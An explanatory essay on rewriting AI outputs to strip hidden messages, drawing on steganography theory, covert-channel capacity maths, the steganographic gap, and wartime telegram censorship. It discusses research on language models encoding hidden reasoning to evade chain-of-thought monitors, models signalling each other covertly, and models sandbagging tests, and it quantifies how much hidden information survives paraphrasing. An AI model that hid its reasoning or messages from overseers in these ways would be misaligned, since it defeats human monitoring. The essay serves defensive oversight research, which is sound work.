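# Rewriting AI outputs to stop hidden messages, and what wartime censorship teaches about it

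## Hidden messages and the idea of rewriting everything

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text, image or object, so that nobody suspects it is there. Its standard model is the prisoners' problem, which the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that read like ordinary prison correspondence. Willie knows the general methods of hiding messages as well as they do, so their only advantage is a secret key they share.

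*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that Simmons used the prison story as a disguise because he wanted academics to take up a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report how many missiles there were but not where they were. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send the forbidden information past the monitors.

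### Wardens who read and wardens who alter

A warden who only reads the letters, called a "passive" warden in the technical literature, looks for signs of a hidden message and raises the alarm when he finds one. This relies on his judgement, so he may miss a well-hidden message and let the whole plan through, or think he sees one in an ordinary letter home and punish innocent people.

An "active" warden alters every letter before he hands it on, while keeping its ordinary meaning. He does not need to detect anything. Alice has to hide her message in some feature of the letter that she can vary without making it look odd, and Willie can vary that feature too. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that if Alice can add a certain amount of noise to an image without visible effect, so can Willie. Bob then reads Willie's changes instead of Alice's message and learns nothing about the escape.

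The argument holds only if Willie understands the correspondence as well as the prisoners do and the hidden information separates cleanly from the open content. If he cannot tell which details carry the signal and may change only some of them, he reduces how much hidden information gets through but does not stop it. He is also limited in how much he may change. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a warden who distorts the letters so heavily, with no evidence against anyone, that he violates the prisoners' rights. A letter also becomes useless if the changes remove what Bob legitimately needs to know.

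In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk and colleagues (2003) called this balance "minimal requisite fidelity", meaning a degree of faithfulness to the original that is high enough for users to accept but low enough to destroy the hidden message. They also built such a warden as part of a firewall, a program that controls traffic into and out of a computer network. The method suits network traffic because published specifications define what every field means, so a warden can determine which details matter and eliminate certain hidden channels completely. Images have no such specification, so the limit depends on human perception. Ordinary prose is more like an image than a network packet in this respect, which causes much of the difficulty with AI text.

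### Covert channels and canonicalization

Computer scientists had worked on a similar problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Closing off files and messages is not enough, because the program could still slow the computer down and speed it up again in a pattern that another program could observe. Lampson called such routes covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The entry *covert channel* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the two ends cooperate and that they break the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights.

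In the broad sense, a covert channel is any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, the gaps between words in a permitted letter can be a covert channel. The channel's capacity is the maximum number of hidden bits it can carry reliably.

Canonicalization rewrites an output into a standard form, so that versions that differ only in unneeded details come out the same. Anderson and Petitcolas sort texts into classes, where all the texts in a class have the same meaning or effect. Alice signals to Bob by choosing a particular text from a class. A rewriter, which may be a censor, a program or a second AI model, stands between them and turns each text x into f(x). Canonicalization requires that f(x) = f(y) whenever x and y belong to the same class. Bob sees only f(x), which is the same whichever text in the class Alice picked, so he learns nothing from her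 choice.

A random replacement works equally well if the random choice does not depend on Alice's version. In practice, a rewriter rarely meets either condition fully, because a reworded sentence tends to keep some trace of the original.

Three operations put the idea into practice:

- **Paraphrasing** says the same thing in other words. Wartime censors did it to telegrams. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, did it to AI text, with a second and weaker model as the rewriter. They wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and carry it over.
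- **Re-encoding** keeps the content and replaces the material or file that carries it, as when a clerk copies a letter onto fresh paper or a program re-saves an image. Every word can stay as it was. Data hidden in the faintest brightness differences of a picture is fragile in this respect: according to Anderson and Petitcolas, almost any trivial filtering disturbs it.
- **Format restriction** allows only certain kinds of message, such as fixed phrases or a form with set fields. Lampson had an early case. The owner of a program must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the bill could encode the customer's data. A suitably restricted form of bill, he wrote, cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though reducing it to zero takes much more.

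Paraphrasing and re-encoding change a message after the sender has composed it. A restricted format takes away most of the sender's freedom before they start composing, and it restricts honest senders too.

### Where a signal can sit

How well any of these operations works depends on what carries the hidden information.

A *formatting signal* is hidden in a text's layout and characters, such as its spacing, line breaks, punctuation or capital letters. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story from the 1980s, which they qualify with "apparently", about the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher. She was irritated by leaks of cabinet papers, so she had the ministers' word processors programmed to mark each document through its word spacing, which would let her trace a leaked copy to its source. Retyping the page would have removed the mark.

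A *wording signal* is hidden in the choice between equivalent expressions. "The train can leave at noon" and "the train is able to leave at noon" mean the same thing, so a writer can send a small amount of information by choosing one over the other. Retyping preserves the signal because the typist copies the words, but paraphrasing disrupts it because the rewriter chooses the wording again.

A *meaning signal* is hidden in what the text says. In Anderson and Petitcolas's example, a short story encodes its message in the places the characters visit and the order in which those places appear. A faithful paraphrase keeps the story's content, including the places, so removing the signal would require reworking the plot. Of the three operations, only format restriction has much effect on a meaning signal, and it works by limiting what anyone can say.

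Wording and meaning are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Roger and Greenblatt note that a paraphraser may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar acronym is real. A cautious paraphraser will keep the acronym because the text may need it, even though the sender could have invented it as the hidden message. So whether a detail is needed depends on what the rewriter knows and what the reader wants the text for.

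### Language models as senders

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the system picks one according to those probabilities. Often several pieces are about equally good. An answer can open with "yes" or "certainly", for example, and if it gives two reasons, they can come in either order. Over a few hundred words, these options multiply into an enormous number of acceptable answers, and the user has no reason to prefer one to another. A model therefore has the same freedom that Alice has in her letters, on a larger scale.

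Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, often improves results on logic and mathematics because the model can read its intermediate results and build on them. An overseer can read the text too. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should check it for intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

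One worry is that a model might hide reasoning from its overseer. Roger and Greenblatt use the term "encoded reasoning" for when a model places intermediate results in the details of its text, where a human reader cannot see them, and uses them later. They showed that this is possible in a toy case by training GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to guess a user's politics from an indirect biography and give the answer that the user would like. The guess took an intermediate step, and models trained to answer at once could not manage it. Models that encoded the result of that step in their choice of a bland opening sentence did better, with no visible reasoning about the user. Openings chosen at random gave no such gain, so the improvement came from the hidden information. Even with direct training, two of the six runs failed to learn the encoding properly.

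Usage of "encoded reasoning" varies. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) use it only for text that is illegible but not disguised as innocent, and call the concealed kind "steganographic reasoning". From here on, "encoded reasoning" means the concealed kind, which is what matters for rewriting. Schulz and colleagues write that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed it in a production model. Their experiments suggest that it is hard to learn. Where models could be trained to do it at all, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a given message.

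However, GPT-5.5, given only instructions and examples, kept up a hidden computation while answering a packing puzzle whose answers contain many arbitrary choices. It got 92% of the results right, compared with 46%, about the rate of guessing, when it had to answer without writing anything down. None of the other eight models in that test succeeded.

The other worry is that models might pass messages to each other. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a related but distinct phenomenon, in which one model embeds information in harmless-looking text and other models decode it. The receiver might be an agent working on the same task, or a model that does not exist yet. Developers often train one model to imitate the outputs of another, a procedure called distillation. The new model also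 learns from incidental details of the text, so information in those details could reach it without any human noticing.

Rewriting can help only with what a model writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable, partly because they get better at reasoning without writing anything down.

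### How rewriting differs from encryption, filtering and detection

Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, which can itself reveal something. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic and found that criminals reacted simply to the presence of encrypted signals nearby. The party in the middle performs canonicalization, which produces plain text that anyone can read. If Alice has encrypted her plan before hiding it, Willie can destroy it without breaking the cipher, because he removes the details that held it.

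A content filter checks the open meaning of a message and blocks what is forbidden. A filter against talk of escape would stop a letter that mentions a tunnel but pass a letter about the weather with an escape plan encoded in its spacing. A canonicalizer would let both letters through in standard wording and spacing, which would keep the mention of the tunnel but remove the encoded plan.

Detection tries to establish whether a hidden message is present. The classical methods compare a suspect text with a sample of texts known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for the reasoning of language models, because collecting the sample requires already being able to tell which texts are innocent. Normal text also differs between models, strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and text with hidden content can look entirely ordinary.

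Rewriting can block hidden messages without anyone having to detect them, but the overseer then won't learn whether a model tried to signal, how often, or to whom. An overseer who wants to know that has to keep the original text for study and pass on only the rewritten copy.

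## Measuring a hidden channel before and after rewriting

An overseer who rewrites every message without looking for signals needs a way to tell whether the rewriting works. One measure is capacity, which counts the hidden bits that could still get through, whatever they are about. Another is the steganographic gap. For a given task, it compares how much a text helps a reader who knows the hidden code with how much it helps one who doesn't.

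### Counting the sender's choices

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Alice can send Bob one bit by choosing between two letters, provided he can tell them apart and they agreed beforehand which one means yes. Choosing one of four letters sends two bits, and choosing one of eight sends three. In general, choosing one of N letters that Bob can tell apart sends log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to N. Letters that look the same to Bob count as one letter.

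Suppose a letter has 40 places where either of two wordings would work equally well, such as "can" and "is able to". The letter then has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, or about 1.1 trillion, so it can carry log₂(2⁴⁰) = 40 hidden bits, one for each place. That is enough for five characters of text at eight bits each.

Willie now applies a fixed rule that turns every version into one of K standard forms. Bob can receive only K different letters, so at most log₂ K bits get through. This limit holds for any code, even if Alice knows Willie's rule. If Willie uses the standard wording everywhere, K is 1 and the letter carries 0 bits. If he recognises only 35 of the places and copies the other five unchanged, K is 2⁵ = 32 and five bits get through. The same calculation gives the capacity of a form with set fields.

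Real options are seldom equally likely. If a model normally writes "can" nine times out of ten, a sender who must match that frequency can hide less information in the choice than if the options were equally likely. Entropy measures the average amount of information in a choice, taking these probabilities into account. It is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over the options, where p is each option's probability. An even choice between two wordings has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 choice has 0.47 bits.

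Roger and Greenblatt calculated the entropy of answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, by adding up the entropy of each successive choice. Answers to general instructions averaged 783 bits in 1,274 characters, and answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits in 807 characters, both a little over 0.6 bits per character. The entropy is the most a sender could hide in such answers without changing how the model normally writes. It covers choices of content as well as wording, so a faithful paraphrase cannot remove all of it.

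### Rewriting only some of the choices

Suppose Willie has no standard wording. At each of the 40 places, with probability r, he tosses a coin to choose the wording again. On average, half of these tosses give Alice's choice, so Bob reads the wrong wording at each place with probability p = r/2.

Each place is now what engineers call a binary symmetric channel: one bit goes in, and it comes out flipped with probability p, whichever bit it was. The capacity of such a channel is

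1 − H₂(p), where H₂(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)).

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about Alice's bit that remains after Bob has read his copy. It is 0 if Willie never flips a bit. At p = 0.5 it is a full bit, so Bob has learned nothing.

If Willie redraws each place with probability 0.9, the flip rate is 0.45 and H₂ is 0.993. That leaves 0.007 bits per place, or about 0.3 bits in the letter. If he redraws with probability 0.5, the flip rate is 0.25 and H₂ is 0.811. That leaves 0.189 bits per place, or about 7.5 bits in the letter.

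A letter with a random quarter of its signals wrong is still useful to Bob, even though he doesn't know which quarter. The remaining 7.5 bits are enough to pick out one message from about 180, and redundancy lets Bob recover the information despite the errors. If all 40 places repeat a single yes or no, he can go by the majority and be right about 99.96% of the time. Even after Willie has redrawn nine places in ten, Bob is right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

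(Strictly, capacity is a rate that a sender can approach over many letters with a good error-correcting code. Within a single letter of 40 places, Alice would have to accept some errors or send less.)

When Willie leaves few places alone, the capacity of each place is roughly 0.72·(1 − r)², where 1 − r is the share he leaves alone. Cutting that share from a half to a tenth reduces the leak by a factor of about 26. The leak reaches zero only when he redraws every place.

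These figures also assume that Bob cannot tell which places Willie redrew. If he can tell, he ignores those places and reads the rest without error, which gives him 20 bits when r is 0.5 and 4 bits when r is 0.9. Those 4 bits are about fourteen times the leak from an unpredictable rewriter who changes as much. A rewriter with fixed habits, such as never touching names or numbers, is closer to this worse case.

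### Estimating capacity from decoding tests

With a real paraphraser, nobody can measure a flip rate place by place, because whole sentences change shape. Roger and Greenblatt test the channel from end to end instead. They hide a random message of n bits in an answer, have the paraphraser rewrite the answer, and ask a decoder for the message. The fraction of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly is f. Their estimate of capacity is

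C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The formula assumes that a message either arrives intact or turns into one of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages at random. Together, the two subtracted terms measure the uncertainty about the decoder's output once the true message is known. Subtracting them leaves the information that got through.

For a 4-bit message that the decoder recovers half the time, the first subtracted term is 0.5, the second is 0.5 × log₂ 30 = 2.45, and C is about 1.05 bits. C is less than half of the 4 bits because, with a short message, Bob also has to allow for the chance that what he reads is wrong. Simply multiplying the message length by the recovery rate, which would give 2 bits here, works only for long messages. If the decoder does no better than guessing, at f = 1/16, the formula gives exactly 0.

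The estimate can be too low because it counts a message with even one wrong bit as a total loss. In an extreme case, Alice puts a 40-bit message straight into the 40-word letter and Willie redraws each place with probability 0.5. All 40 bits arrive intact about once in 100,000 letters, so the formula gives about 0.0002 bits, although the channel's real capacity is 7.5 bits. A test on a few hundred letters would probably produce no successes.

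Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates. One treats each bit of the message as a separate channel with its own flip rate, like the calculation for the letter. This fails in the opposite situation, where messages survive whole or not at all. In the 4-bit example, it would give about 0.65 bits instead of 1.05. They found that it drastically underestimated some hiding methods. The other estimate sorts failures by the number of wrong bits. It gave the highest figures, but mostly by fitting noise, and it gave 0.1 bits for 256 purely random messages. Their overall results did not depend much on which estimate they used.

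A weak decoder also lowers f, so a low f may not mean that the rewriting worked. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models hide messages in 7,200 texts and checked the texts with both a fixed program and a decoding model. In 168 texts, the program could reconstruct the message but the decoding model failed. Results also depended on which model did the decoding. On the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

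Successful decoding can also overstate what a text carried, because the decoder may guess a likely word from a damaged signal. Tailor and colleagues altered 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, and in 44 cases Gemini still gave the original message. Roger and Greenblatt avoided this problem by using random bit strings, which have no pattern to guess from.

Conspicuous signals, such as an invented name that contains the message, need a different calculation because their capacity depends on who notices them. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each independently spot the message a fraction q of the time. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser misses it, so f is q(1 − q) and the capacity is roughly n·q·(1 − q). With 30 bits and q = 0.9, the capacity is still about 2.7 bits per answer.

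All these figures cover only tested hiding methods. Roger and Greenblatt wrote theirs as programs that could call on language models at will, to make the tests demanding. The tests may overstate the danger, because such programs can run long calculations and share settings in advance, which a model might be unable to do. They may also understate it, because a model with long training might exploit regularities of language that no human programmer has thought of.

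### Low rates over long outputs

Capacities add up when the rewriter treats each stretch of text independently. A hundred of the heavily rewritten letters, at about 0.3 bits each, can carry about 29 bits in total.

Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing, under the right conditions, held even their best hiding methods to 3 bits per kilobyte. A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters of English, which in the Llama answers contained more than 600 bits of choice. At that rate, a megabyte of paraphrased text could still carry 3,000 hidden bits, or 375 characters of plain text. A 128-bit encryption key would fit into 43 kilobytes, roughly 7,000 words, and AI agents that work for days can write far more than that.

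How much this matters depends on what the sender needs. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment on guessing a user's politics, the hidden intermediate step was one of 18 election years. Encoding it takes log₂ 18 = 4.2 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes of text at the paraphrased rate. A model that hides its reasoning needs each result before it can take the next step, so Roger and Greenblatt propose paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought, letting very little hidden information pass from one stretch to the next. A sender with one short message for another model can spread it over a large amount of text.

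Computer security has long had the same problem with slow leaks. The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels measures them in bits per second. Developers had to calculate each channel's maximum rate, assuming no noise or other activity interfered. In one system, two channels had rates of about 48 and 0.5 bits per second. American evaluators generally tolerated channels below 1 bit per second, but even 1 bit per second amounts to 86,400 bits a day. The guide also advised developers to consider channels in combination, although no rule required it.

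Some of the guide's remedies resemble Willie's coin tosses. Many operating systems numbered new processes in order, so one program could signal to another by starting a process or not. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduced that to a negligible rate while barely slowing the computer. Adding decoy processes to disturb a channel cut its capacity by up to about 75%, but slowed the computer more.

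A hidden channel's capacity does not limit what the sender and receiver already have in common. A forum post, *Some thoughts on protecting against LLM steganography*, points out that if a model has learned a fact or goal in training, passing it to another run of the same model takes zero bits. Rewriting can stop a model from passing what it has just worked out to a later run, but that run will have the same dispositions anyway.

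### Defining the steganographic gap

The same post observes that a ten-bit message can convey anything from zero to ten bits, depending on the reader. Someone who looks only at the first bit gets one bit. Capacity is the most that any reader could extract. An overseer also wants to know how much useful information the intended reader gets from a text beyond what the overseer gets. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap measures this difference.

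The overseer first chooses a task with a question X, a correct answer Y and a way of scoring answers, such as the percentage that are right. For a given reader, U(Y | X) is the best average score that the reader can reach from the question alone. U(Y | X, Z) is the best average score when the reader also has the suspect text Z. The difference is the information in Z that this reader can use:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

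The overseer works this out for two readers. The receiver knows the hidden code. The other, which Anwar and colleagues call the Sentinel, is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know it. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(Sentinel).

With accuracy as the score, the unit is percentage points. If both readers would score 50% by guessing, and the text brings the receiver to 90% and the Sentinel to 60%, their gains are 40 and 10 points and the gap is 30. The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

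Δ / I(receiver) = 1 − I(Sentinel) / I(receiver).

Here it is 0.75. Three quarters of what the receiver gained from the text was out of the Sentinel's reach.

The 40-word letter shows how the gap relates to capacity. Suppose all 40 places in the letter repeat the answer to one question, whether the escape is tonight. The Sentinel is a guard who reads as well as Bob but lacks the code, so he can only guess.

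| What Willie does | Capacity left (bits) | Bob right | Guard right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Redraws each place with probability 0.5 | 7.5 | 99.96% | 50% | 50 |
| Redraws each place with probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 74% | 50% | 24 |
| Always uses the standard wording | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Redrawing half the places removes four fifths of the capacity but barely changes the gap, because this task needs only one bit. The normalised gap is 1 in the first three rows, because the guard never learns anything, and undefined in the last row, because Bob's gain is zero. The normalised gap measures the share of the useful information that is private, but not the amount, so a before-and-after test of a rewriter also needs the plain gap.

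A rewriter can close the gap between the receiver and the Sentinel by removing the information from the text or by making it readable to the Sentinel. The second is better for an overseer who wants to know what the text was for. Comparing the two readers also helps to distinguish removing a signal from damaging the open content, because damage that harms both readers equally doesn't change the gap.

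### How the reader and the task change the gap

A weak Sentinel can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden a message. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a text that is only a noisy hint about a yes-or-no answer. A sensible reader gets 69% right, while a reader who always gives the same answer gets 50%, a gap of 19 points.

The gap depends as much on the Sentinel's knowledge of the code as on its general ability. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips in code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 against a Sentinel that had learned none of the words and 0.29 against one that had learned half of them. It also shrank when the Sentinel could reason at greater length, because it worked out the code more often. They therefore recommend comparing several Sentinels. A gap that persists against very capable ones is better evidence of hiding, though a gap alone never proves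 that the hiding was deliberate. An overseer who cares about human oversight could also use a human reader as the fixed Sentinel.

Nobody knows either reader's best possible score, so researchers estimate it by prompting models. If they underestimate the Sentinel's score, they detect steganography that isn't there, and if they underestimate the receiver's, they miss real steganography. A model that knows about the test might underperform on purpose.

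The choice of task can matter even more. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues put the words of some reasoning texts into a simple letter cipher and left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, because the Sentinel could follow the numbers, but it rose sharply when the task was to find out whether the text mentioned being tested. A single hidden bit can produce a very large gap if it decides the answer, while a hidden mark that identifies which company's model wrote a text uses capacity but produces no gap on a task to which the mark is irrelevant.

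This makes the gap most sensitive to hidden information that somebody could use, but only for the uses the overseer thought to test. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden message shows no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. Adding tasks never makes evasion easier. A second proof covers messages that become useful only when combined with a fact missing from the test, such as one a model meets only in real use. The test would also miss a message that the receiver acts on long afterward.

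### Measuring without samples of clean text

Measuring the steganographic gap requires a text that the overseer can show to both the receiver and the Sentinel, and a safe setting in which to score their answers. Unlike classical detection methods, it does not require a sample of innocent texts. It can also reveal a hiding method that no statistical test could detect, because the receiver still does better on the task than the Sentinel.

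The classical definition of security, which compares the probability distribution of innocent texts with that of texts containing hidden messages, is a special case of the normalised gap. Suppose the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, with even odds that it does. The receiver can always tell, so seeing the text raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 1/2. The best possible Sentinel compares the two distributions and is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, a gain of TV/2. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV, which is 1 when the hiding is perfectly undetectable and 0 when the Sentinel can always detect it. This version requires knowing both distributions, which the overseer can avoid by choosing a task about what the hidden information would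 be used for.

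## How wartime censors reworded telegrams

In both world wars, British and American examiners read messages sent abroad, looking for military information and spies. When a telegram seemed slightly risky but they had no evidence against the sender, they sometimes changed the wording and sent it on, much as an active warden would.

### Who read the messages

At the start of the First World War, Britain censored private mail to enemy countries. According to *Censorship* (Irving, 2024), it gradually extended this to almost all mail entering or leaving the British Isles. The legal powers predated the war: an act of 1908 required the Postmaster General to detain mail when he received a warrant, and an act of 1885 had a comparable rule for telegrams.

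In the Second World War, a Postal and Telegraphic Censorship department did the same work on a larger scale. Its staff followed regulations from 1938 that they nicknamed "The Bible". They had to stop anything about military operations, troop movements, shipping or arms production, and they could stop anything that might damage British prestige or morale.

Examiners received a sample of the mail in bundles of twelve letters. They checked the address, slit the envelope, looked for hidden writing and read the letter. If they found nothing of interest, they sent the letter on. Otherwise they passed it to a more senior censor, who could remove a passage, "condemn" the whole letter or give it to the security services. The department also had staff overseas. *The Codebreakers* (Kahn, 1973), a history of secret writing, describes 1,200 British examiners in a Bermuda hotel, where they caught two German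 spies by reading mail between the Americas and Europe.

The United States set up its Office of Censorship twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Executive Order 8985* let its director censor mail, cable and radio messages to and from foreign countries "in his absolute discretion". The office's *U.S. Censorship Regulations* (1943) defined "communication" broadly enough to include carrier pigeons and word of mouth.

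Kahn counts 14,462 examiners in 90 buildings, who opened a million pieces of overseas mail a day. PBS gives the same number for all the office's employees, so one of them must be wrong. Most of the staff dealt with letters. *Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Other's Mail* (2004), an online exhibit on American censorship, puts the postal division at more than 10,000 civilians at its peak.

The office also monitored about 350,000 overseas cables and telegrams a week. The U.S. Army's *Civil Censorship* (1965), a later manual for occupied territories, assumes that a trained censor can handle 200 to 300 cables in an eight-hour shift, or about one every two minutes. At that rate, about 230 censors working six shifts a week could have read all the wartime traffic.

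### What a censor could do with a telegram

Telegrams were easier to reword than letters. The addressee got a fresh copy written out at the receiving end, so he never saw the sender's handwriting or spacing, and a changed word looked like any other. To change a handwritten letter, a censor would have had to forge the sender's handwriting or copy the whole letter out. Censors generally cut out the offending passage instead, and Kahn mentions that millions of Americans became familiar with letters cut this way.

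Irving reports that British censors read most telegrams and passed them unchanged, but reworded those they considered a minor risk. According to Kahn, American censors "sometimes paraphrased messages" to remove any hidden meaning. The American director had the authority for this, because the clause that granted his powers named no particular treatment and left the choice to him. Neither Irving nor Kahn gives a figure for how often censors reworded telegrams.

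The U.S. Army's 1965 manual lists seven things a censor could do with a cable: pass it, delete part of it, delay it, return it for correction, cancel it, suppress it or send it by a different route. The list does not include rewording, which the Army may have rejected or left to individual judgement. The manual dates from twenty years after the war, so it is only indirect evidence of what wartime censors did.

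These actions have different effects on a hidden signal:

| Action | What the addressee receives | Effect on a hidden signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The text as the sender wrote it | None |
| Delete | The text without certain passages | Removes a signal in those passages only |
| Reword | The same news in other words | Disrupts a wording signal where the words change |
| Delay | The same text, later | Can disrupt a signal in the timing |
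| Return for correction | A new version by the sender | None, because the sender can put the signal back |
| Suppress | Nothing | Stops it, unless silence also had an agreed meaning |

Rewording a cable protects against hidden signals only if someone other than the sender chooses the new words. Returning the cable for the sender to reword doesn't give that protection.

British censors were fairly open with letter writers. They stamped the letters they handled, and if they refused to deliver one, they normally returned it with a slip explaining why. Irving describes a similar procedure for telegrams but does not make clear whether senders found out that their telegrams had been reworded.

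Under the 1965 American rules for cables, telegraph companies could reveal what a censor had done only if he had cancelled a cable or returned it for correction. When he deleted part of a cable, a clerk typed the rest on a blank form. A cable's heading gave its word count, so the censors made sure the addressee did not see the original count, since he might have noticed that something was missing. The censors filed the sender's version with the new one, so they could still study what they had removed.

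### "Father is dead"

Kahn tells a story, which he dates to the First World War, about a censor who received a cablegram that read "Father is dead". The censor changed it to "Father is deceased" and sent it on. Soon afterwards a reply arrived on his desk: "Is Father dead or deceased?"

The story is poorly attested. Kahn calls it censorship's "classic tale" but gives no name, date, country or cable office that would connect it to a real telegram. He cut all the source notes from the 1973 abridgement. He also wrote that he had no room in it for new material, so the story was presumably in the original 1967 edition, about half a century after the supposed event. An earlier printed version may exist, since he presents the tale as already well known among censors. The story also resembles a joke. It is safer as an illustration than as evidence that rewording ever exposed a spy.

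"Dead" and "deceased" mean the same thing to an ordinary reader, so a sender could use the choice between them as a hidden signal. If a censor chose the word instead, the addressee could no longer tell what the sender had meant to signal.

The reply exposed the correspondents because it contained the word "dead", which the censor had removed. A grieving relative who reads that Father is deceased has no reason to ask whether he is dead. The question makes sense only if the two words had different agreed meanings and the addressee suspected that somebody had tampered with the telegram.

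Someone who rewrites messages without looking for hidden signals normally doesn't learn who was signalling. Here, the rewording also worked as a test, but only because the addressee made a mistake. If he had trusted the telegram, he would have acted on the wrong message without the censor knowing. If he had been more careful, he would have waited for a second telegram that confirmed the first. The test also depended on the reply being handled by someone who remembered the change.

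How the censor chooses the new word also matters. Always writing "deceased" would remove the signal. But if he always swaps "dead" and "deceased", an addressee who knows this can reverse the swap and still receive the full bit.

Changing a word here and there in a longer telegram would leave much of the hidden information readable, as Willie's partial rewriting did. A censor with two minutes per telegram probably could not do much more to most of them.

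Even thorough rewording would not remove a signal carried by the news itself. The Department of the Army's *Basic Cryptography* (1950) gives the example of "Son born today" as a code for "Three transports left today". A censor could change the telegram to "Boy arrived this morning", and the recipient would still understand the hidden message.

### Delaying and reordering messages

The time a message arrives can carry information, as its wording can. If a telegram would be equally natural on Monday or Tuesday, the sender can use the choice of day as a signal. A censor who delays the telegram takes this choice away without changing the open content, just as paraphrasing takes away the sender's choice of words.

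According to Kahn, American radio listeners in the Second World War used to ask stations to play particular records. The Office of Censorship worried that a song could signal to a waiting German submarine that a convoy was sailing that day, so it told stations to hold mailed requests for an irregular, unspecified time before playing the record.

The delay had to be irregular. If a station always waited three days, the submarine's crew could count back three days. Suppose instead that the station waits one to seven days, each equally likely, and that a spy mails a request on Monday to send one message or on Tuesday to send another. Ignoring time in the post, a Monday request leads to a broadcast between Tuesday and the following Monday, and a Tuesday request to one between Wednesday and the following Tuesday. A broadcast on any of the six days from Wednesday to Monday is equally likely in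 either case, so the crew learns the message only if the broadcast falls on the first or last Tuesday. This happens one time in seven, so the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.14 bits.

Holding all requests until a common release time would work better if both requests were released together, because the timing would then be standardized and carry no information. Neither method hides which song the listener asked for, or whether anyone asked at all.

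The 1965 manual also allowed censors to hold a cable for security reasons and then pass it unchanged, apparently because some military news is harmless once it is out of date. These delays were a poor defence against timing signals. Nothing on the form showed that the censor had held the cable, but under the standard rule its heading kept the original date and time, so an addressee who could see them would know when the sender had filed it. To remove a signal in the filing time, the censor would have had to replace the original time with the time of release.

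The order of several telegrams can also carry a signal. Three telegrams can arrive in six different orders, enough to carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million, enough for almost 22 bits. Sorting the telegrams by a fixed rule, such as alphabetically by addressee, or shuffling them at random would remove this signal. The manual does not list reordering separately, but uneven delays have some of the same effect because later telegrams overtake earlier ones. Reordering fails if the addressee can restore the original order from the headings.

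### Paraphrasing to protect a cipher

Armies also paraphrased telegrams, but to protect their ciphers. After deciphering a secret message, a headquarters often had to share its contents with many people or release them to the public. An enemy might have recorded the enciphered version from the radio. If he then obtained the exact original text, he could compare the two and work out how the cipher operated, which would help him read other messages.

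*Basic Cryptography* (TM 32-220), a 1950 Army manual that replaced two from 1944 and 1945, therefore told staff to paraphrase such a message very carefully before distributing it. Unless they had special permission, staff also had to paraphrase a message before sending it again in a different key, so that the enemy could not compare two encipherments of the same words.

The instructions are much more detailed than anything Kahn or Irving reports about censors. The writer should change the order of the sentences, move the subject, verb and modifying phrases within each sentence, and replace as many words as possible with synonyms. The writer should also use pronouns or expressions such as "the former" in place of repeated words and proper names.

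An invented message might read, "Nine ships left Halifax at noon. The ships expect to reach Liverpool on the 14th." A paraphrase might read, "Liverpool can expect nine vessels on the 14th. They sailed from Halifax at midday." The paraphrase changes the order, the grammar and several words, but keeps the place names, the number of ships and the date because the message would be useless without them.

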